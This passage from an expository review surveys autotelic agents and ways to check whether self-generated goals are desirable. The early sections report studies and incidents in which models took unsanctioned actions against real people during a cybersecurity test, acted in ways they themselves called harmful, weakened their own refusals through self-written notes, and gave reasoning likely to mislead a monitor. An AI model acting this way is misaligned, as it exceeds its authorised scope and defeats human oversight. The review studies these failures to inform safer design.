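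The experiment had 40 such cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one run, a language model acting as judge rated 14 of GPT-5's responses and 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's as unsafe, meaning against the interests of the user or the business. Without the records, none of the seven models tested gave an unsafe response. The results show that a capable model can give a record of success more weight than the interests of the person it is serving. They don't indicate how often this would happen in practice, because the researchers wrote the records so that the most successful action would be a bad one.

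The models sometimes resisted following the record. In one medical case, the user had been shot, but the record favoured reassuring people over sending them to hospital. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested deep breathing, while Claude 4 Sonnet disregarded the record and told the user to call emergency services. Shao and colleagues think obviously high stakes trigger a model's safety training more strongly. If so, a model's judgement will be least reliable for goals whose harm is moderate or hard to see.

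Notes that an agent writes for itself can weaken its refusals without any change to the model's weights. A coding agent based on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote notes on strategy while fixing ordinary software bugs. With those notes in its prompt, its refusal rate for malware requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat the notes only as a reference raised the rate to 66.9%.

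### Recognising harm and acting anyway

A language-model agent can usually recognise harm when someone asks about it, but it may not drop harmful goals without a separate check. Evidence for this comes from a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation that tests AI models. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. People had set the overall task, so this is evidence about the intermediate goals an agent adopts while carrying out an assigned task.

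Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding more and more information that the person affected was real and unrelated to the test. They then separately let the model continue the task and asked it about the action it was about to take. With about four additions, the model usually answered that the action would be harmful and outside its task. With 16, it still took the action in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to take the action, it went ahead in 3 of 25 samples.

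Six of the seven models in this experiment often acted in ways that they called harmful when asked. The size of this gap between behaviour and judgement depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. The models may also have sometimes recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it.

The models answered a direct question better than their own behaviour would suggest, so asking about a goal in a separate step could be worthwhile, but only if the answer can stop the agent. An agent that knows enough to answer correctly may never use that knowledge while it is working. Among the runs in which models went ahead, only 11% to 57%, depending on the model, included explicit reasoning about harm.

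Järviniemi and colleagues also provide the best evidence that a lack of capability can act as a safeguard. They ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each attempted the most serious unsanctioned action. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 7% of samples, and GPT-6 Astra did in 32%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did in 8% and Mythos 5 in 60%. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 held back, they usually cited a practical obstacle in their reasoning, and less often that the action was harmful or out of scope. The researchers think this may partly explain why more capable successors attempted the action more often.

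More capable models don't always behave worse, however. The rate was 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, both released after Mythos 5, and these models mostly held back because they considered the action harmful or outside the task. They also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would persist outside one. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs the model stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently if it believed them.

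### Can a sandbox and later safeguards deal with the problem?

The argument against rejecting harmful goals is that they do no real damage in a closed simulator. A simulated robot can drop a kettle of boiling water, and the reset refills the kettle. The robot may even learn something useful about handling kettles. Rejecting such goals would give up that practice for no immediate gain in safety.

Safeguards on actions can then protect people when the agent leaves the simulator. Shao and colleagues recommend isolating any code the agent writes, keeping records so that people can reverse its changes to itself, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. Such safeguards can also catch an agent that pursues an acceptable goal by harmful means, as Mythos 5 did, which a check on goals can't do. Since designers need these safeguards anyway, they may reasonably ask what a check on goals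 would add.

Later safeguards have more to catch as the agent improves, because more harmful goals become achievable. If a household robot's achievable harmful goals increase from 30 to 50, safeguards that stop 90% of them let through 5 instead of 3. They would have to stop 94% to keep the number at 3. A safeguard that examines one action at a time may also lack the information it needs. Picking up an iron, carrying it across the room and putting it down are all ordinary actions, but together they are dangerous if the iron is hot and the robot puts it down on a cloth.

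Monitoring the agent's reasoning gives more context, but that reasoning can be misleading. Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming, on poor evidence, that the people affected were part of a simulation. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the model's behaviour in a separate incident because similar reasoning made the behaviour look acceptable.

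The sandbox also has to be closed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In a UK AISI test where the internet connection was deliberate, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

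Such failures appear rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious as the four. But a goal generator may run thousands of times in the same environment, so one configuration error can expose every harmful goal it proposes.

### What carries over from the sandbox

Even if the sandbox contains everything the agent does, the agent keeps the skills it learned there when it leaves, since that is the purpose of the practice. The skills that RATs learned in play helped another agent with tasks that agent had never seen, and a designer can't assume that only useful skills will transfer.

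Whether a skill is harmful depends on the goal it serves. Opening a child lock, for example, is useful when a parent asks for it. The physical robot that used skills from RATs had its goal generator turned off, so it could not invent harmful uses for them. If the generator had stayed on, each new skill could have let the robot achieve some harmful goals that were infeasible before, like the 20 in the household example.

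There is less evidence about habits. Shao and colleagues found that models refused less often after self-training, which shows that tendencies can change during the process. But the practice tasks were harmless, so the results don't show that practising harmful goals makes the change worse. They also cite an experiment by other researchers in which training a model on deliberately insecure code led to misaligned behaviour in unrelated areas. That is more direct evidence of carry-over, although people, rather than the model, chose the harmful examples.

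Some of the damage seems easy to prevent. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) studies models that, after harmless training in reasoning, learn to reason their way out of refusing harmful requests. Adding as few as 50 safety examples to the training made a 7-billion-parameter model reject most harmful requests without making it worse at reasoning. But in about 37% of the model's safe responses, its reasoning still included attempts to justify complying.

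Shao and colleagues had less success adding safety training after self-training. They trained one Absolute Zero model on 1,000 pairs of answers, with the safer answer in each pair marked. Its share of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64%. Adding safety examples during self-training may work better than adding them afterward, though the two studies used different models and methods. In both studies, the examples came from outside the agent's own practice, because a record of successes and failures doesn't contain them.

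The sandbox argument is therefore strongest when people test the agent after its practice, fix the problems they find, and set its goals from then on. An agent that keeps learning after it leaves the sandbox needs repeated tests, and the interval between them matters. Shao and colleagues tested an agent every ten rounds in a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Some time after the test at round 50, it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating for it.

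## Deciding what makes a goal desirable

Someone has to decide which goals are useless or harmful before anyone can build a check that keeps them out. Older designs for artificial agents dealt with this question first, because every goal in them began as a desire.

### Agents whose goals begin as desires

A belief-desire-intention agent keeps separate records of what it believes, what it wants, and what it has committed to doing. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes how such an agent can make decisions without weighing every possible action. Some of its options are ways of carrying out a plan it already has, such as visiting the library or the bookshop to get a book it intends to read. Others arise when a change in its surroundings gives it a chance to satisfy a desire or avoid a threat.

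A compatibility filter then discards options that conflict with existing plans. If the agent plans to pay for the book in cash, it drops the idea of spending all its cash on lunch. An override can bring back a discarded option that meets certain conditions. The agent then deliberates over the remaining options, weighing them in light of its beliefs and desires.

Bratman and colleagues accept that a quick compatibility filter will make mistakes. A "leaky" filter lets through some incompatible options, and a "clogged" one blocks some compatible ones. A feasibility verifier makes the same two kinds of error. But the compatibility filter is meant only to save time, and a later stage judges whether the remaining options are worth pursuing. If a feasibility check is the only filter, there is no later stage to make that judgment.

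*The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics* (Paglieri and Castelfranchi, 2006) divides the route from desire to action into four stages. The right-hand column below adds the nearest equivalent to each stage in an agent whose only filter is a feasibility verifier.

| Stage | What the agent's beliefs have to settle | Equivalent with a feasibility verifier alone |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Is there a reason to want this? | None; the generator produces a sample |
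| Evaluation | Is it impossible, already true, or going to happen anyway? | Estimate of validity |
| Deliberation | What would it cost, what does it conflict with, and how valuable and urgent is it? | None |
| Checking | Does the agent have the skill, the opportunity and a suitable action? | Estimate of feasibility |

A feasibility verifier therefore covers the second and fourth stages and skips the two that concern whether the goal is worth having. It covers the second stage only partly. An agent achieves the goal "the ice cube on the counter melts" every time by doing nothing, so a verifier that checks only success rates would accept it.

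The agents in earlier sections start with samples, such as RIG's random codes or the reward functions that a language model writes in *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL*. Paglieri and Castelfranchi hold that an agent can't activate or pursue a goal without beliefs that give it a reason to. "This would be good practice" may be such a reason, but then someone has to say what the practice is for.

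The reason for a goal can also disappear while the agent is pursuing it. *The role of goals in belief selection* summarises an influential account by Cohen and Levesque in which an agent keeps an intention until it believes the intention has been achieved or has become impossible. Under such a simple rule, a robot sent for an umbrella would keep looking for it after the rain had stopped. For Paglieri and Castelfranchi, an agent needs supporting beliefs to keep a goal as well as to adopt it.

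These older designs show where an agent should test whether a goal is worth pursuing, but they don't supply the standard for that test. The desires in them are the agent's own, so a burglar's plans could pass all four stages. An agent that works for people needs to get its standard from them.

### Where a standard can come from

Suppose a household robot's goal generator proposes "recycle the papers on the kitchen table". Most of the papers are junk mail, but one is an unpaid bill. Whether the goal counts as desirable depends on where the designer gets the standard.

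One option is to list target tasks and count a goal as desirable if practising it makes the agent better at them, as Bailey and colleagues did with their 3,323 theorems. This is easy to measure, but somebody has to write the list and keep it up to date. Some researchers avoid the work by treating every possible task as a target. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* gives the usual aim of open-ended learning, which in simplified form is to find the controller settings $\theta$ that maximise

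$$\mathbb E_{g\sim\tau}\big[R_\theta(g)\big],$$

where $R_\theta(g)$ measures how well the robot performs on a goal $g$ that someone assigns after the practice phase, and $\tau$ is the distribution of those goals. If $\tau$ covers everything possible in the kitchen equally, skill at throwing the bill away counts as much as skill at filing it. A shorter list doesn't necessarily help with harm. If "clear the table" is on it, putting the papers in the bin is useful practice.

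A user could instead state a purpose, such as "keep the kitchen tidy". This takes very little effort, because one sentence covers many goals that nobody thought to list. But the goal about the papers also fits that sentence, although a human helper would probably realise that tidying doesn't include throwing away bills. Sigaud and colleagues reviewed three autotelic systems in 2021 and found that none could work out what an instruction implies beyond its literal content, or recognise that someone was trying to teach it. Today's language models are much better at working out what an instruction implies. However, people may not know what they want, and language models can't fix that. A column from the Association for Psychological Science raises this problem as an objection to the whole idea of having computers work out what people want.

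People can often recognise a good result that they couldn't describe. Quanta Magazine reported in 2022 that researchers had taught robots to do backflips by having people watch short clips of several attempts and choose the best one. The same method could compare goals, but ranking 1,000 of them takes at least about 8,500 comparisons in the worst case, even with efficient sorting, which is roughly 24 hours of work at ten seconds each. A designer can avoid most of that work by training a model to predict the raters' choices, but the model's predictions will reflect whatever the raters missed. For example, a rater who sees only a clip of a clear table can't know about the bill. Quanta considered it unclear whether such methods could teach machines subtler human values.

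A language model's estimate of what people find interesting is even easier to obtain, and OMNI and its successor, OMNI-EPIC, use it as their standard. According to Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?*, OMNI-EPIC trains an agent on a new task only if the task is interesting. Putting the papers in the recycling bin might well count as interesting for a robot that has never used the bin.

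The last option is a written rule, such as "never throw away anything without asking its owner". This is the only one of the five standards that would clearly stop the robot, provided it can tell that the papers belong to someone. Rules are also easy for an auditor to read, but they handle context poorly. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* points out that pouring hot water into a mug is fine and pouring it onto someone's hand isn't. A rule against pouring hot water would forbid making tea, and a rule against hurting people leaves the robot to work out when pouring would hurt someone.

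### Ranking goals and forbidding them

Target tasks, comparisons and interest scores all rank an agent's possible goals from better to worse. Rules usually prohibit some goals entirely, and a user's stated purpose can do either.

Even a good desirability ranking doesn't make prohibitions unnecessary, because a robot that always pursues its top-ranked goal will pursue a terrible one if the alternatives are worse. Suppose putting the papers in the bin scores −5. When the alternatives are wiping the table and emptying the dishwasher, both with positive scores, the robot leaves the papers alone. By midnight it has finished the useful chores, and the generator's only other proposals are to unplug the freezer (−8) and to pour the medicines down the sink (−9). The robot then throws the papers away, because that goal now ranks highest even though its score hasn't changed.

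Many agents also choose partly at random, to keep exploring. If the robot picks goals with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, and the other nine proposals all score 1, the chance of picking the papers is

$$\frac{e^{-5}}{e^{-5}+9e^{1}}\approx 0.00028,$$

or about one in 3,600. A robot that chooses 100 goals a day would get round to it about every five weeks.

The obvious repair is a cut-off at zero. But scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero. A common model gives the chance that people prefer goal $A$ to goal $B$ as

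$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the differences, so it fits the raters' answers exactly as well, and the papers now score +5. A designer can fix the zero by including "do nothing" among the options that people compare. This identifies the goals that are worse than inaction. It still doesn't identify goals that should stay off limits however large the benefit.

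Prohibitions don't help the agent choose among permitted goals, most of which may be as useless as moving the shovel in Minecraft. They also have to specify how much risk is acceptable, because a robot that must never risk breaking anything can't wash a glass. Limiting the risk of each goal doesn't limit the total risk. If the robot accepts a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking something each time it washes a glass, it has a 95% chance of breaking something at least once over 3,000 glasses.

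### The purpose framework

Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, try to combine both kinds of standard in one scheme for robots that set their own goals. The newest version of the paper is titled *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots*. In an earlier paper, *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, Romero, Bellas and Duro discuss how to design a purpose for a robot in open-ended settings.

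A purpose is what a designer or user wants the robot to learn, do or avoid, wherever it is. "Sort the fruit into different containers" is a purpose. A goal is what that purpose means in a particular place, such as bananas in a basket and pineapples in a crate, or apples in a pot and pears on a plate. The actual arrangements of fruit that satisfy a goal are its state-goals.

The robot has its own internal version of each purpose, which the paper also calls a desire. Desires come in two kinds. Needs are ones that the designer builds in, such as keeping the battery charged or not damaging objects. Missions are ones that the robot acquires later, usually from a user, and fruit sorting would be a mission. (The belief-desire-intention literature uses "desire" for anything an agent wants, whereas here every desire is supposed to derive from something a person wants.)

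Formally, each purpose has a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to abstract descriptions of situations. The purpose is the set of descriptions to which somebody isn't indifferent:

$$P=\{e:\ u(e)\neq 0\}.$$

Utilities can be negative, which is how the framework represents things to avoid. Now let $S_{\text{human}}$ be the set of states in a given place that a person, looking at them, would count as falling under the purpose, and let $S_{\text{robot}}$ be the set that the robot would count using its own sensors and its own version of the purpose. The two are aligned when

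$$S_{\text{human}}=S_{\text{robot}}.$$

Suppose the user means "sort by kind" but the robot has learned "sort by colour". In a shop with yellow bananas and brown pineapples, both versions pick out the same arrangements, so the condition holds and the robot passes any test there. In a kitchen with red apples, green apples and green pears, it puts the green apples with the pears. Baldassarre and colleagues therefore require a match across places. An auditor who tests in only one place may not be able to tell the two versions apart.

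The example illustrates the human-robot alignment problem, which is how to make the robot's version of a purpose match the person's. The purpose-goal grounding problem is how to turn a correct purpose into the right goals in a particular place. A robot that understands "sort by kind" may still mistake a green apple for a pear and put it in the same wrong container. Explaining the purpose again won't help, because the robot needs better vision.

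Matching the set of states isn't quite enough, because a purpose includes situations that people want to avoid as well as those they want to bring about. A robot could identify exactly the right states but give their utility the wrong sign. For missions, the framework prevents this by copying the person's utilities to the robot. Designers set the utilities of needs by hand, so those utilities require a separate check.

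The framework also distinguishes two ways a robot can satisfy a purpose. Someone who asks for sorted fruit is happy if the robot can reliably produce one suitable arrangement. Someone who says "learn to manipulate fruit", planning to give specific orders later, wants it to be good at as many fruit goals as possible. For the second case, Baldassarre and colleagues propose maximising the robot's average competence over all the goals under the purpose. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time at two of ten such goals and never at the rest would satisfy the first user, but its average for the second is only 0.18. This objective is close to the one Florensa and colleagues used for their ant, but it averages over goals that somebody wants instead of every reachable spot.

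The other two problems are competence acquisition, which is learning to achieve the goals once the robot has them, and arbitration, which is deciding between competing purposes. Of the four problems, a feasibility verifier helps only with competence acquisition.

For arbitration, Baldassarre and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot with a need to charge its battery and a mission to visit a person during the day. The robot adds up the utilities after multiplying each by a priority:

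$$U=\sum_i \pi_i\,u_i.$$

In the scenario, charging has priority 2 and visiting has priority 10. The robot keeps visiting until it risks a flat battery, and at night it sometimes passes close to the sleeping person. The user fixes both problems by lowering the priority of visiting to 5 and giving visits at night a negative utility.

Whether it would work in practice depends on the utilities, and the paper doesn't give numbers for them. Suppose a daytime visit is worth 1, a night visit −1, and charging an almost empty battery 3. By day, visiting used to score 10 and charging 6. Visiting now scores 5, so the robot charges instead, as the user intended. But if the only charger is beside the bed, charging there at night scores $6-5=1$, while staying away scores 0. The robot therefore goes in and disturbs the sleeper, because the negative utility lowers the score for doing so but doesn't forbid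 it.

The framework allows for this, since a designer can require the robot to satisfy certain purposes, such as safety, before it considers any others. With "don't disturb sleeping people" as the first of these, the robot stays out of the bedroom and its battery runs down. That may be right for a robot that visits people but wrong for one that monitors a patient's breathing.

Baldassarre and colleagues also suggest that a robot might adjust its priorities according to current feasibility or recent success rates. This makes sense for chores, since there's little point in insisting on one that the robot can't do today. But it would be a mistake for prohibitions, because a robot that kept failing to avoid disturbing people would give that goal less and less priority.

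The paper contains no experiments. It treats objectives as end states and leaves out ongoing processes for simplicity, so it barely addresses how the robot reaches those states. Neatly sorted fruit is the same state-goal even if the robot took some of it from a customer's bag.

### Learning about blue cubes

*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* tests one part of the framework in simulation. A robot arm stands on a table with two boxes and three cubes, one red, one green and one blue. The user says "learn to manipulate blue objects" or "learn to manipulate green objects". Software converts the speech to text, an object detector lists what is on the table, and a language model picks out the objects relevant to the purpose.

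The robot then practises without assigned tasks, starting each time with its gripper near a relevant object. Its reward has three equal parts. One is for novelty, measured by how much several learned models' predictions of an action's effect differ. The other two are for having the gripper within 15 cm of a relevant object and for raising the object at least 5 cm.

After practice, the researchers gave the robot 24 goals in the form of images:

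- 6 arm postures;
- 2 goals of reaching the blue or the green cube;
- 8 goals of pushing one of those cubes to a target position;
- 8 goals of picking one up and putting it in the correct box.

The red cube was always a distractor. One baseline was LEXA, which explores only for novelty and was the basis for the researchers' own system. The other was their own version of ALAN, whose code isn't available. ALAN also starts the gripper near objects, but it rewards the robot for any change it makes to its surroundings.

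Robots with a purpose did better than both baselines on goals involving the relevant cube. On picking and placing, the baselines hadn't started to learn. The purpose-directed robots did somewhat worse on goals involving the other cube, and all methods did about equally well on postures. The researchers call the advantage significant, but they give success rates only in a chart, with standard errors, and each average comes from just three training runs (nine for LEXA).

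The loss on the other cube is good evidence that the stated purpose changed what the robot learned, but it's less clear how much of the gain came from having a purpose. Unlike either baseline, the purpose-directed robot got a reward for lifting, which is most of the difficulty in picking and placing. A robot with the same reward for lifting any cube would have been a fairer comparison. The researchers reply in part that their robot also improved at pushing and placing, which they hadn't rewarded directly.

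The standard in this experiment is also quite coarse, because it selects objects, not goals. Dropping the blue cube on the floor fits "learn to manipulate blue objects" as well as putting it in a box does. This hardly matters with cubes, but if the purpose were "learn to manipulate kitchen knives", the language model could choose the right objects and the robot could still practise throwing them.

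### Whose purposes count

The examples so far have had one user with one set of wishes. The purpose framework allows for several people, each with their own purposes, and suggests changing priorities from one user to another. But it includes only the purposes of designers and users. It leaves out the concerns of visitors, neighbours and the customer with the bag of fruit unless a designer or user happens to share them.

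The user corrected the robot after seeing that its night visits had disturbed a sleeping person. If the sleeper had been a lodger in another room, the user might never have found out, or might not have cared enough to change the settings.

Definitions of alignment often leave open what makes a goal desirable. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* defines full alignment as making decisions that we would agree with on reflection, "individually or collectively", depending on whom the AI is aligned with. The designer has to decide the rest, and one way is to add up everyone's utilities. Suppose an agent could clear a table shared by four housemates by throwing away the papers on it, including one housemate's unpaid bill. If the other three each value a clear table at 1 and the bill's owner values losing it at −2, the total is +1, so the agent throws the papers away.

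Giving everyone a veto would protect the fourth housemate but could leave the robot with little to do. If each of 20 people in an office independently objects to 5% of the robot's goals, only 36% of the goals remain. It might work better to let users rank goals as they like, subject to prohibitions that they can't switch off and that protect anyone the robot could affect. These prohibitions would cover people's bodies, belongings and privacy, but not differences of taste about how the robot should spend its time.

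Designers can build such prohibitions into the framework as needs that take priority over any user's mission. They then have to guess what bystanders would object to, usually without having met them. Unlike users, who can give the robot a new mission if they dislike the result, bystanders have no equivalent way to correct it.

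## Adding a desirability check to a goal generator

Designers can add a desirability check to every kind of goal generator described so far, but not always in the same place. An autotelic agent trains its generator, draws proposals from it, picks one and pursues it. A check can act at any of these steps:

- In the generator's training loss, the quantity that training reduces, it makes wanted goals more common among future proposals.
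- In the proposer's reward, it does the same for a proposer that learns by trial and error.
- As a weight at selection, it makes the agent more likely to pick wanted goals from the proposals it already has. OMNI does this when it multiplies a boring task's weight by 0.001.
- As a veto before pursuit, it removes a goal so that the agent never attempts it.

Weights and vetoes don't improve the goals that the generator proposes. If only 1% of proposals are desirable and the generator writes five per round, as the one in RATs did, about 95% of rounds contain no desirable goal. In those rounds, a filter can only choose the least bad proposal or reject all five. A loss or a reward can raise the 1%, but it affects only later proposals and doesn't stop the agent from pursuing the current goal.

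### Which generators allow which check

A training loss works best when goals are numbers, such as a position or a colour. Software can then calculate how a judge's score would change if the goal shifted slightly, and adjust the generator to improve the score. Sentences can't be varied in such small steps, so designers who train language models as proposers usually score each finished proposal and use the score as a reward.

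| Generator | Training loss | Proposer's reward | Weight at selection | Veto before pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that outputs numbers (setter-solver, Goal GAN) | Yes, given examples or labels | Possible | Yes, if it draws several goals | Yes |
| Model of past images (RIG) | Only by changing the images it trains on | No | Yes | Yes, once the goal is readable |
| Language model in training (Absolute Zero, R-Zero) | By imitating wanted tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
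| Language model with fixed weights (LMA3, RATs) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Proposer that acts first (Alice, Explorer-Zero) | By imitating wanted tasks | Yes | For the solver only | Too late for the proposer's own actions |
| Random changes to old tasks (POET) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed task library (FIND) | No | No | Yes | People apply it when they write the library |

Some of these additions are small. Goal GAN could label a goal 1 only if it is both desirable and suitably difficult. Desirability could also become a fourth factor in the product that Nguyen and colleagues use to choose goals.

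FIND would need a bigger change if its library became open-ended. Fang and colleagues used eight reversible tasks, many of which leave the table ready for another task. They suggest that future robots could work out for themselves how to rearrange a scene between tasks. Those rearrangements would also be goals that nobody had approved, so a veto would have to cover them.

When a proposer acts in its environment before writing a task, as in Explorer-Zero, a veto on the task can only keep the solver from repeating any damage the proposer has done. Such a proposer needs a check on each of its actions, or an environment where a reset undoes everything. In Absolute Zero, the solver attempts each task eight times to measure its difficulty, so a veto must come before this measurement to prevent those attempts.

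### Describing a goal so that a judge can read it

RIG's goals are latent codes, which people and language models can't interpret directly. Before anyone can judge such a goal, RIG's decoder has to turn the code back into an image, and a vision-language model may then have to describe the image, for example as "the iron is lying face down on the cloth". If a goal is given as coordinates, software can look up which object they refer to and what is nearby. It might turn "Cup at (0.42, 0.17)" into "the cup is two centimetres from the edge of the table".

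A description can leave out the most important fact, such as whether an iron is hot, which the camera image doesn't show. The judge needs to get that information from another source. The judge also needs information about what the goal would change. "The medicine cabinet is open" is a worrying goal if the cabinet is locked, but not if somebody has just opened it. Software can therefore compare the goal with the current scene and give the judge a list of the differences. The list covers only what the goal specifies, so a goal that specifies only a cup's position still allows the robot to knock over a glass while moving the cup.

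When a goal is written as code, the name of the reward function may not match what it rewards. If a function called `store_potato` returns 1 when the potato is in the bin, the agent will learn to throw potatoes away. The judge should read the code, or a summary of it that the proposer didn't write.

A judge can do without words altogether if people can supply examples of wanted goals in the generator's own format.

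### A desirability loss in the setter-solver system

Racanière and colleagues took that approach in 2019. Their system has three networks. The setter generates goals. The solver receives one at the start of each episode and gets a reward of 1 if it achieves the goal in time. The judge predicts whether the solver will succeed.

The judge trains on the solver's results with the same cross-entropy loss as MAGELLAN's predictor. For a goal $g$ it outputs a number $J(g)$, which the function $\sigma$ converts to a probability. The judge can learn from a single attempt per goal, whereas Goal GAN needs several.

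The setter takes random noise $z$ and a requested feasibility $f$ and produces a goal $g=S(z,f)$. The network also runs backwards, so the software can calculate how likely the setter is to produce any goal. The setter is trained with three losses.

The validity loss makes the setter more likely to produce goals that the solver has achieved, whether or not the setter had assigned them:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{val}}=\mathbb E\big[-\log p\big(S^{-1}(g+\xi,f)\big)\big].$$

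Here $g$ is an achieved goal, $\xi$ is a little noise that prevents exact memorisation, and $S^{-1}$ is the inverse of the setter. This applies hindsight relabelling to the goal generator instead of the agent.

The feasibility loss makes the setter produce goals as hard as requested:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{feas}}=\mathbb E\big[\big(J(S(z,f))-\sigma^{-1}(f)\big)^2\big],\qquad \sigma^{-1}(f)=\ln\frac{f}{1-f}.$$

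Suppose the software requests $f=0.5$, for which $\sigma^{-1}(f)=0$. If the judge gives the goal a 90% chance of success, then $J=\ln 9\approx2.2$ and the loss is about 4.8. If the judge gives it 60%, the loss is about 0.16. The judge's weights stay fixed during this step, so the setter can reduce the loss only by changing its goals. The software requests every feasibility from 0 to 1 equally often, which gives the solver a mixture of easy and hard goals.

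The coverage loss keeps the goals varied by penalising the setter for producing the same ones often:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb E\big[\log p(S(z,f))\big].$$

These losses say nothing about which goals people want. Racanière and colleagues explain why that matters with the example of a self-driving car that learns to do flips, which would be novel and difficult but not much use. They therefore add a desirability loss for cases where the designer knows the distribution of wanted goals. A fourth network, the discriminator $D$, compares examples from that distribution with the setter's goals. Its training minimises

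$$\mathcal L_{\text{disc}}=\mathbb E_{g\ \text{wanted}}\big[D(g)\big]-\mathbb E\big[D(S(z,f))\big],$$

so wanted goals come to have low values of $D$ and the setter's goals high ones. The setter's total loss then includes

$$\mathcal L_{\text{des}}=\beta\,\mathbb E\big[D(S(z,f))\big],$$

which pushes its goals towards low values of $D$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strong the push is.

The discriminator is of the Wasserstein type, which can give the setter a useful direction even when its goals look nothing like the wanted ones. Suppose goals are single numbers, the wanted ones lie near 10, and the setter currently produces 1 and 2. An ordinary discriminator would soon classify both as unwanted with near certainty, so the setter would have almost no difference between them to learn from. A Wasserstein discriminator can give 2 a clearly better value than 1. A large gap between the setter's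 goals and the wanted ones is normal early in training, because the goals a beginner can achieve may have little in common with the ones people want.

### What targeting achieved

Racanière and colleagues tested the desirability loss in two simulated worlds. In one, colour-finding, the agent moves around a furnished 3D room. Its goal is a pair of colours that it has to bring side by side into the centre of its view, which may require carrying one object to another. The wanted goals were pairs drawn from 12 colours: the primary and secondary colours and slightly muted versions of them. An agent acting at random hardly ever achieves one of these pairs.

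In alchemy, the agent walks around a small grid with four two-coloured objects. It can't put down an object it is carrying, and when it walks over another, the two combine into a new one. Its goal is to make an object with particular colours. The objects' colours change every episode, so the set of possible goals changes too. The desired goals were the hardest ones, which required combining half of the objects.

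| How the solver got its goals | Colour-finding | Alchemy |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted goals only | Learned nothing | Started learning earliest |
| Setter without the desirability loss | Learned the wanted goals eventually | Nearly as good as with the loss |
| Setter with the desirability loss | Learned them much faster | Reached mastery sooner than with wanted goals only |

In the colour-finding task, an agent that practised only the desired goals never succeeded, so it never got a reward to learn from. The setter generated easier intermediate goals, and the desirability loss steered them towards the 12 colours. Performance on randomly chosen colour pairs didn't suffer.

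In alchemy, the wanted goals were somewhat feasible from the start, so the agent could learn from them directly. They also contained information that the setter lacked, because every wanted goal was possible with the objects in that episode, whereas the setter first had to learn which combinations were possible. Once it had, the agent learned better from the setter's goals than from the wanted goals.

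A designer can use this difference to decide whether the extra loss is worth adding. If the agent already succeeds at some wanted goals, starting with those may be enough. The loss is more useful when the wanted goals are out of reach and intermediate goals could lead in many directions. The evidence is limited to two worlds with three runs per condition, and the researchers show the gains in speed as curves, without giving numbers. They also had to tune $\beta$ separately for each world, to 5 for colour-finding and 1.5 for alchemy.

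The loss does not reliably prevent harmful goals. It pushes the setter towards the wanted goals, but the other three losses push it elsewhere, and the solver attempts every goal the setter produces. The discriminator's training data also contains no examples of harmful goals. If the wanted goals were cups in the middle of a table, a cup balanced on the edge might get almost as good a value as one safely away from it.

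### Usefulness in the proposer's reward

A language model can learn to propose useful tasks if its reward includes an estimate of usefulness. Bailey and colleagues got this estimate from a guide that rated each theorem. *CompassPlay* (September 2026) describes a way to calculate it by estimating how much practice on a task would help the solver with reference problems that people have chosen.

Let $\mathcal L_{\text{ref}}(\theta)$ be the solver's loss on the reference problems when its weights are $\theta$. Let $g$ be the gradient for a proposed task, which is the list of slopes that show how its loss would change with each weight. A training step of size $\eta$ on that task changes the weights to $\theta-\eta g$. For a small step, the benefit to the reference problems is

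$$\mathcal L_{\text{ref}}(\theta)-\mathcal L_{\text{ref}}(\theta-\eta g)\approx\eta\,\langle g,g_{\text{ref}}\rangle,$$

where $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient for the reference problems and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. CompassPlay divides by the lengths of the two gradients, so that its reward depends only on how well their directions agree:

$$r=\frac{\langle g,g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}.$$

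Suppose a model has only two weights and the reference gradient is (1, 0). Before dividing by the gradients' lengths, a task with gradient (3, 4) scores 3 and one with gradient (1, 0) scores 1, even though most of the first task's effect is on a weight that doesn't matter for the reference problems. After dividing, the scores are 0.6 and 1. In a test with one run of each version, dividing by the lengths raised average accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on coding and 3.0 on mathematics.

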